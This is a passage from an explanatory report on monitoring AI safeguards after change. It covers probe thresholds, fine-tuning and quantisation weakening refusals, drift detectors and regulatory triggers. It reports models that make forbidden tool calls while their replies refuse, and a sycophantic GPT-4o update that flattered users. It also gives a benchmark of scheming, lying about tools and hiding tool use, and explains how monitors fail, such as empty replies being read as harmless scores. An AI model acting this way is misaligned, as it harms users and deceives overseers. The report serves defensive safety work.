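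However, a deployed probe uses a threshold, and AUC doesn't depend on one. Suppose the scores of the company's harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and an update lowers every score by one standard deviation. The scores keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But at the old threshold, the miss rate rises from 2% to about 15%, while the false alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.02%. The reviewers' queue would shrink from about 200 flags a day to 34, which they might take for good news. If the update instead raised every score by the same amount, they would get about 1,900 false alarms a day.

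Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that real model updates can change a probe's false alarm rate substantially while barely changing its AUC. They set thresholds for a false alarm rate of 1% and then applied 16 public model updates, which gave 18 comparisons. With the thresholds unchanged, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.6 points. Eight of these 11 large shifts were among the nine comparisons in the first half of the study, and three were among the nine in the second, so the overall rate is not a reliable estimate for other updates. The halves differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, and Shire and Kim can't tell which caused the difference.

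They also fine-tuned a model themselves. For the same amount of training, fine-tuning meant to make the model safer changed the probe's error rates more than general fine-tuning did, so a company shouldn't assume that a safety update will improve its probe.

The false alarm rate is easy to restore. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from their scores, which on average brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The company could do the same with 10,000 harmless requests, setting the threshold so that the probe flags 50. With only 50 flags, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.37% to 0.66%. The company should then test the probe on its 2,000 harmful requests at the new threshold. If the probe still misses about 40, the update has only moved the scores. If it misses many more, the update has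 damaged the signal, and the company needs to repair or retrain the probe.

Duan repairs a probe by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using prompts that need no labels. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, though according to Shire and Kim, it counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 70%. When Shire and Kim tried realignment with one common kind of map, the false alarm rate at the old threshold was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, so a realigned probe also needs a new threshold.

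### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals trained into a model. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when all the training examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their paper, among others, for the finding that 100 such examples can be enough. The choice of examples also matters, according to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). Because harmless examples can cause the problem, a company can't prevent it by screening its training data for harmful content.

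The effect still appears in recent tests. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though harmful training data did more damage. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. This method kept much more of the original safety than ordinary fine-tuning, but it can make the model learn less. In one comparison, accuracy on maths problems was 63.5% with the method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

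If the company fine-tunes its assistant on questions about gardening, it should therefore rerun the whole refusal test, including the parts unrelated to gardening. It should count harmful replies as well as refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the two measures can lead to different conclusions, because a model that doesn't refuse a harmful request can still give a harmless reply.

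### Compressed copies

Quantisation barely affected the ranking of Duan's probes, but it can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. Nine of them wrote about as well as the originals, or better, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point fall was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose text-quality score rose by 8 points, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it.

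Compression can weaken a model's refusals or strengthen them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B did worse than its original in a test of replies that had already begun to comply, continuing into harmful content 24.2% of the time, against 18.0%. Human labels put that difference at 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit compression increased both deception and compliance with harmful requests, and that deception was more sensitive to it.

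Kaya's method is a good template for any before-and-after test. It gives both versions the same prompts and counts only those with different outcomes. For Llama, 67 of the 400 outcomes changed, 54 towards refusal and 13 towards compliance, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kaya also tested an 8-bit copy, almost identical to the original, which changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in one test, but in both directions, so the overall rate hardly moved. If 40 of 400 verdicts change at random, the rate can easily move by up to three points, so a company that saw a two-point fall in refusals would have little reason to blame the compression.

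One popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no effect on either of the two models in which Kaya found a change, and it changed refusals by less than three points in Kadadekar's tests. That makes it a sensible first choice, but neither study included a model above about 7 billion parameters. Other 4-bit formats behaved differently, so a result for one compressed copy doesn't carry over to another. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes patching the safety of quantised models, but a patched copy is another changed model and needs the same comparison.

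### Refusals in chat and with tools

A company can also leave its model untouched and give it more to do. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools, adding one change at a time. The table gives the percentage of requests that five of the models refused:

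| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Refusals fell when the model could see the tools, even if it was told to reply in words, and fell further when it had to use them. The researchers used a language model to judge the chat replies but looked for specific tool calls in the last two columns, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, every model refused less when told to use tools, and refusal rates in chat poorly predicted the size of the drop.

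In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so their wording differed from the chat versions. The design of Rodríguez and colleagues is therefore better evidence that the tools themselves matter.

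A model may refuse a request and still act on it in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. In 219 cases, the model's final reply refused the request after the model had already made a forbidden tool call, even though the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) warned against unauthorised actions. Anyone who read only the replies would have counted these cases as successes.

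Adding a safety warning to the system prompt helps some models more than others. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the warning cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Cartagena and Teixeira found that changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A company that edits even a few sentences of its system prompt should rerun its safety tests with tools available.

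Strengthening the model's internal refusal signal worked less well. Gupta and colleagues could nearly eliminate unsafe calls this way, but only by also suppressing harmless tool use or degrading the output. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the activations still show whether a request is harmful when tools are present, although it takes a stronger signal to make the model refuse. A probe might therefore catch requests that the model no longer refuses, if the company sets the probe's threshold using requests made with tools.

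Newer models also refuse less often when they act than when they reply in text. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot using its cameras. Six of the models also controlled the real robot this way, and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

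Some models failed to recognise an object, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When the models were given a list of the objects and asked for a plan in words, they refused to put a can of compressed air on a burner in 51 of 70 samples, but they never refused when they had the same list and controlled the simulated arms. The study used only one wording for each task, so different instructions could change the exact rates. Sun and colleagues also suspect that models refuse more when they recognise a test, in which case refusal rates outside tests would be even lower.

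If the company adds an email tool to its assistant, it should repeat the refusal test with a simulated email tool and count the tool calls as well as the replies. It also has to make sure the simulated tool can't reach real systems, because the machines in Anthropic's tests could, even though they were supposed to be isolated. The company still needs the gate whatever the result. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls didn't make the models attempt fewer of them, so a company that relaxed its gate because nothing bad had happened would be removing what had prevented the harm.

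### An empty reply read as a score

A single setting can disable a safeguard. Some companies use a reasoning model as a monitor. This kind of model works through a problem in hidden text before it answers, and the hidden text counts towards the reply's token limit. If the limit is too low, the model uses up its tokens before it gives a score, and it returns nothing.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this with o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software that read the replies treated an empty one as a default score, so the monitor appeared to be working. If the default means "harmless", such a monitor approves everything.

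A quick check with ordinary requests could miss a milder version of this fault. With o3, half of the harmless requests got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful requests altered to evade a classifier needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, most of the harmless requests would get a score and most of the altered harmful ones would not. The harmful requests also differed in length, so harmfulness may not be the cause of the gap. Leong measured this only on o3, and the exact limits will differ for newer models.

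The company would face this risk if it sent borderline requests to a reasoning model. It should count valid scores separately for harmless and harmful requests, and repeat the count whenever it changes the limit, the monitoring prompt or the model. A new version that reasons for longer could start to fail under the old limit. Leong advises treating an empty reply as a failure, so the company would send the request to a reviewer.

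### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These checks all look for known kinds of failure, but an update can also change behaviour that nobody is testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

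The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no measurements of how much each change contributed.

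The new version's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

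The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

A new test for sycophancy will catch the same problem next time, but probably not a different one. The invented company could look for changes it hasn't thought of by sending 300 recent requests to both the old and the new model and having its reviewers compare the replies. If they find nothing wrong with any of the new replies, the company can be 95% confident that problems its reviewers would recognise affect fewer than 1% of such requests. Someone also needs the authority to delay the launch if the reviewers are uneasy but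 can't say exactly why.

The company should keep the old model ready in case it has to switch back to it. If the classifier is a probe, the company must also store the old probe and threshold, because the ones set for the new model would give the wrong error rates on the old one.

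## Detecting shift after deployment

Once the assistant is in use, the company can monitor three things:

- whether the traffic as a whole has changed;
- whether a single request is unlike the ones used to build the classifier;
- whether the classifier misses more than it did in the test.

Only the miss rate bears directly on safety, and measuring it requires labels. Software can check the other two on unlabelled requests as they arrive, but traffic and the miss rate can change independently, as in the example of long requests.

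### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers. To monitor a classifier with it, engineers store the scores from a normal period as a reference and compare them with the scores of the most recent requests, say the last 100. These recent scores form a sliding window, because each new one pushes out the oldest. For every possible score x, the software works out what share of each set is at or below x. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

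D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 80% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.15. The software raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit.

Leong tested this on four guard classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singapore's colloquial English, long multi-turn texts, jailbreaks from public databases, and prompts with machine-optimised endings. To set the limit, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

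In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a parallel stream with no switch. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 requests after the switch. The other runs failed because the alarm came before the switch or the parallel stream also set one off. No run failed because of a missed shift, since all 800 streams with a switch eventually set off an alarm.

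The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Using ShieldGemma's scores, the monitor detected the reworded prompts after 86 requests and the optimised endings after 28. Using scores from DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier, it detected them after 28 and 37 requests respectively. A company that replaces its classifier therefore can't assume that the old monitor settings will suit the new one.

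Leong cautions that these were constructed shifts. Mostly harmful prompts completely replaced harmless ones, which is a very large change in traffic. The study measured whether the monitor detected a change in the scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate. In a simulation of a partial change, the KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of requests were of the new kind. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected the change when 4% of requests were of the new kind, but took about 930 requests to do so.

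False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these figures. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set off an alarm. The invented company gets about 33,000 requests a day, or about 67 such streams, so at those rates it would have one to six false alarms a day.

Varied traffic makes false alarms even more frequent. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations into the harmless prompts, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. On mixed traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was near 100% in one run and below 7% in another, and Leong doesn't claim that CUSUM works on such traffic. The company should set its limit using its own traffic, collected over several weeks to include weekends and month-ends.

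### When the correction does nothing

After an alarm, Leong also tried to correct for the shift with weighted conformal prediction. A second classifier compared the embeddings of old and new requests to estimate the density ratios.

For three of the four guard classifiers, this second classifier separated old requests from new ones perfectly. It gave every old request almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong allowed, and the equal weights corrected nothing. An engineer could easily overlook this because the effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which normally means the weights are sound. But the effective sample size is highest whenever all the weights are equal, even if they are all at the minimum.

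The cause seems to be partly geometric. Each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred requests, a linear classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two groups. Leong checked this by randomly splitting one set of ordinary requests in two and training a linear classifier to tell the halves apart. For one guard classifier, the linear classifier sorted its training requests with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on requests it hadn't seen.

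Leong tested compressed embeddings on only one shift, the jailbreaks from public databases. The method's set of possible answers was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Keeping only the 32 directions in which the embeddings varied most raised the actual rate from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the weights collapsed again. All the old cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the right answers had changed along with the inputs, and these gains carry no guarantee.

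### Why the scores hide changes in rare harm

Even a perfectly calibrated KS test has a blind spot when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the distribution of all scores is

F_all(x) = 0.999 · F_harmless(x) + 0.001 · F_harmful(x)

Suppose only the harmful requests change. F_harmful can't move by more than 1 at any point, so F_all can't move by more than 0.001. With n requests in the reference and n in the window, the standard KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). For that limit to be as low as 0.001,

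n ≈ 2 · 1.36² / 0.001² ≈ 3.7 million

At a million requests a month, the company would need nearly four months to fill one window, even for the most extreme change possible, in which every harmful request's score drops from very high to very low.

The change the company has been worrying about is smaller. If long requests go from 10% to 50% of the harmful ones, F_harmful moves by at most 0.4 and F_all by at most 0.0004. The test would need about 23 million requests per window, or nearly two years of traffic, to detect this change, which triples the miss rate. But office workers who start pasting in harmless documents could set off an alarm within hours.

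The company can detect the change much better by monitoring only the harmful requests that its reviewers confirm. In a normal week they confirm about 230, of which about 21 are long. After the change, more than 100 would be long, an increase that would be obvious without a statistical test. But if the classifier missed every harmful request in Welsh, the company would learn nothing about those requests from the confirmed cases.

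### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. In principle, it could flag the Welsh requests the day they first arrive, before anyone knows whether they are harmful.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such detectors help a guard model catch kinds of failure absent from its training data. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find new ones for a test. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 labelled conversations, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD.

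They combined the guard model with two detectors. One uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each successive word of a conversation. The other uses Mahalanobis distance. It fits a bell-shaped cloud to the guard model's activations on safe conversations, then measures how far a new conversation lies from the centre, counting a given distance for more in directions where the cloud is narrow. The combined score is

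guard score + λ · unfamiliarity

where λ is as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar harmful conversations that the monitor catches. Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of failures caught, using a guard model with 9 billion parameters:

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
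|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 39% to 45% with Mahalanobis distance and to 46% with both detectors. Those averages include the familiar conversations in the top row. For the seven unseen kinds alone, the average rose from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both. Adding detectors to a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked at least as well as using a guard model about 20 times bigger without them, so they improve detection without requiring a much larger model. They still missed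 most of the unseen failures.

Perplexity was little help in detecting the tool failures because only a few words in each conversation were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect. The Gemini probes that averaged over long prompts had the same weakness.

These gains come with false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing the share of failures caught.

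If 1% of the company's traffic were harmless Welsh requests, a detector that flagged 98.4% of them would add about 330 flags a day to a queue that can take 300. After a correction as effective as the Swahili one, the detector would add about 25 a day. The company could probably make such a correction within a day if someone on its staff reads Welsh and can confirm the 20 examples are harmless. It would also need a stricter limit on false alarms than the benchmark's, because flagging 1% of ordinary traffic would fill the queue by itself.

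### The objection that these detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to detectors built on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Training pushes the classifier to learn only the features that separate those classes. If it has learned to tell trucks from cars, it may confidently label a dog as a truck because some feature of the dog matches one it associates with trucks.

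These detectors use the classifier's features or its uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. An unfamiliar input can produce features similar to those of familiar inputs. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 54%, barely better than chance, because the classifier's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

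A classifier's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A familiar photograph that contains two objects makes the classifier uncertain, and an unfamiliar photograph may not make it uncertain. Across 14 image models, detectors based on uncertainty accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted more than 92% of examples from two other datasets.

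Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It could then recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

Perplexity doesn't depend on a classifier, but Li and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that estimate how probable an input is. We can't tell whether a text is more probable under some other source just from knowing that it is improbable under the old data. In one of their experiments, detection improved steadily as they made the model of the old data worse.

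Some poor results may simply come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Fixing this flaw raised the AUC from 33% to 91%. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

The results on MOOD suggest a better reply: a detector can be useful without recognising everything unfamiliar, as long as it catches some failures that the guard model misses and doesn't raise more false alarms on familiar conversations. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught more of each of the seven unseen kinds of failure. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, whose argument helps to explain why the monitor still caught under 2% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training.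 A flag from an OOD detector gives the company a good reason to read a request, but the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that the request is familiar.

### Tracking the miss rate with a lifetime limit on false alarms

To find out whether the miss rate has risen, the company has to label some cases and run an ongoing statistical test on them. Ordinary significance tests don't suit this because they are designed for a single look at the data. If nothing changed and the company ran a separate test at the 5% level every month, it would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

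Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a procedure that the company could run indefinitely:

1. From the old test, calculate an upper limit U on the old failure rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that is acceptable.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower limit L on the failure rate in use, with a method whose limits hold at all times at once.
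4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If the failure rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, a limit the company chooses. The labels can arrive late or in batches. The inputs or right answers can change in any way, but the cases must be independent.

A gambler can show how a limit can hold for ever. Suppose she starts with £1 and bets that the classifier's miss rate is above 3%, the most the company can accept. Each time a reviewer labels a randomly chosen harmful request, her money doubles if the classifier missed it and shrinks to 0.969 of its value if the classifier caught it. At a miss rate of exactly 3%, she gains nothing on average:

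0.03 · 2 + 0.97 · 0.969 ≈ 1

At any lower rate, she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the assistant's lifetime. If the miss rate is really 6%, her money grows by about 1.2% per harmful request and typically reaches £20 after about 250 of them.

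Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their procedure on distorted pictures of handwritten digits, with an alarm set for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although to a person it arguably looks the least harmful of the distortions they tried. A drift test on the pictures could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

A test that averages over the assistant's whole deployment is slow to detect late changes. If the miss rate is 2% for a year and then jumps to 6%, the average doesn't pass 3% for another four months. The company can avoid this delay by starting a new test with every labelled case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The lifetime limit on false alarms then no longer holds, and the only guarantee is that false alarms are at least 1/δ labelled cases apart on average. To keep them rare, the company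 would have to choose a much smaller δ.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, also use betting but try to identify the cause of a problem. Their method ranks each new error among the errors on old labelled cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler can't profit from predicting them. A second monitor bets only on changes in the inputs. When it detects one, the main monitor starts reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs. There are then three possible outcomes:

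| Inputs have changed | Main monitor raises an alarm | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Yes | Yes | A covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No | Yes | A concept shift |

On three datasets with a harmful concept shift, *WATCH* raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average, against 537 to 803 for the comparable method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their method raises an alarm only when the failure rate has clearly passed a limit, whereas *WATCH* responds to any change in the pattern of errors that its weights don't account for. When false alarms were controlled less strictly, the advantage of *WATCH* was much smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

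The company should also be cautious about the diagnosis. The main monitor can raise an alarm because the estimated weights are wrong, as Leong's usually were for guard classifiers. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on tables of numbers and small images, not on text.

### Choosing which requests to label

All of this depends on labels, and the 250 harmful requests in the gambling example have to include the ones the classifier missed. The reviewers would have to read about 250,000 random requests to find 250 harmful ones, which would take seven years at their spare capacity of 3,000 a month.

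*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to remove the need for labels, but any such method has to assume that something observable still tracks the errors, as label-free estimates of accuracy do. It is more dependable to read more of the requests where misses are likely. Suppose half of the misses are among the 10,000 passed requests each month that score closest to the threshold. The company's limit of 30 misses a month then allows 15 in this group, or 0.15%. If the rate there doubles to 0.3%, the gambler needs about 5,200 labels to reach £20. Reviewers who spend 2,500 of their 3,000 readings a month on this group would find the problem in about two months.

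They should choose the other 500 at random from the remaining passed requests. A sample of 500 is far too small to measure a rate of 20 in a million, but if a new kind of missed request made up 0.6% of the traffic, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example in the first month. If they never sampled requests with low scores, they could not find a kind of request that the classifier confidently passes.

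To combine the groups into one estimate, the company has to record each request's chance of selection and count each miss as 1 divided by that chance. A miss found among the 2,500 requests selected from 10,000 counts as four, while a miss found among the other 500 counts as almost 2,000. A single miss among those 500 would dominate the estimate, so running a separate sequential test for each group is better. If it runs two tests, the company should allow each a 2.5% chance of a false alarm to keep the total at 5%. Each test then raises an alarm at £40, which takes somewhat longer to reach.

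Requests flagged by user complaints or an out-of-distribution detector are worth reading because they can prove that the safety measure misses some cases. They can't be used to estimate how many it misses, because the chance that a request gets flagged is unknown or depends on what users report.

The company can detect some failures without any new labels. Every day, it could send the live system 20 harmful requests that the classifier caught in testing. An unchanged classifier will catch them again, so a single miss means something in the system has broken or changed. This check doesn't show how users' requests have changed.

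### What an alarm should trigger

A drift alarm is a reason to label a sample of the new traffic soon and, if the classifier works well on it, to reset the monitor on that traffic. The alarm alone doesn't justify changing the safeguard. When an OOD detector flags a single conversation, Feng and colleagues suggest blocking the response or reporting the conversation to the developer for review. An alarm about the miss rate, by contrast, calls for a response that affects many requests at once.

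The quickest response is to make the threshold stricter. The reviewers can handle about 100 more flags a day, so the company can let the false alarm rate rise from 0.5% to about 0.8%. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this would lower the miss rate from 6% to about 4.3%, still above the 3% limit. The extra flags would also take up all the time the reviewers use for labeling passed requests, so the company could no longer measure the miss rate when it most needed to.

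Deferring doubtful requests to people has the same difficulty. If long requests are the problem and make up 10% of traffic, sending them all to reviewers would mean over 3,000 reviews a day. That would create a backlog like the one Waymo had during the San Francisco power cut.

The remaining option is to withdraw the feature. If the assistant refused long requests until the company had retrained and tested the classifier, it would miss about five of the 500 short harmful requests a month. Even if everyone who had sent a long harmful request rewrote it as a typical short one, the classifier would miss about ten, well within the limit of 30. But the assistant would refuse 100,000 requests a month, nearly all of them harmless. If the danger lay in a tool, the company could instead remove that tool from the allowlist and leave the rest of the assistant available.

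Even the faster labelling plan takes about two months to raise an alarm, which is too slow for a newly published jailbreak. The company should therefore let a single confirmed report of a serious miss trigger the same response as a statistical alarm. Before launch, it should decide who can withdraw a feature at night or at the weekend, and have that person test the switch once.

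## Deciding which changes require a new evaluation

Monitoring is for unplanned changes, but the company makes many of the changes to its assistant itself, so it can decide in advance whether its old test results will still apply. It can't repeat every test after every minor change, and it shouldn't leave the decision to people who are in a hurry to launch. The company can borrow from rules that regulators have already written for this problem.

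### Triggers in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet the Act's safety and security duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of that chapter said they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The company with the invented assistant would therefore almost certainly be exempt.

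The Code has two levels of testing. Developers run the lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points and must justify them. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer), or the model's affordances, such as access to tools. The Code sets no numbers, so one developer might test every month and another each time training compute doubles.

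The full assessment identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds protections and starts again. A developer does this before putting a model on the market. It repeats the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

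- A condition has come about that the developer itself had listed as one that would invalidate its justification.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
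- New developments suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have improved materially.

The first ground is the most useful to the company, because it requires a developer to list in advance what would change its mind. The glossary doesn't define "material", so on the other grounds a developer has to judge whether its own change is large enough to matter, and the developer has a commercial interest in deciding that it isn't. The company's list of operating conditions can serve the same purpose as the developer's list.

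If a developer deliberately makes a change that triggers the full assessment, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. Developers also repeat the assessment at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing about the model has changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe" to a reference model. They can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

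### Models that count as similarly safe

A similarly safe model is also exempt from testing by outside evaluators. To qualify for a given risk, it has to meet three criteria:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
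3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safety measures, that could materially increase the risk.

The second criterion concerns a model's capabilities, but a model can become less safe without becoming more capable, as some of Kadadekar's compressed models did. Those models were much smaller than the ones the Code is meant for, but a large model could change the same way. The third criterion would then disqualify the model only if the developer knew its refusals had weakened, which the developer might not know without testing them.

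A developer can choose a reference model that has completed the full assessment or that was on the market before the Code's publication, provided it knows the model well and has no reason to think the risks unacceptable. These criteria allow a model that skipped outside evaluation to become the reference for the next one, so ten successive models could each be slightly more capable than the last without an outside evaluator testing any of them. Samwald and colleagues want signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which ought to prevent this, but it would be safer to compare every new model with the last one that an outside evaluator tested.

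### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI. Manufacturers generally have to apply for authorisation again when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software might have to apply each time.

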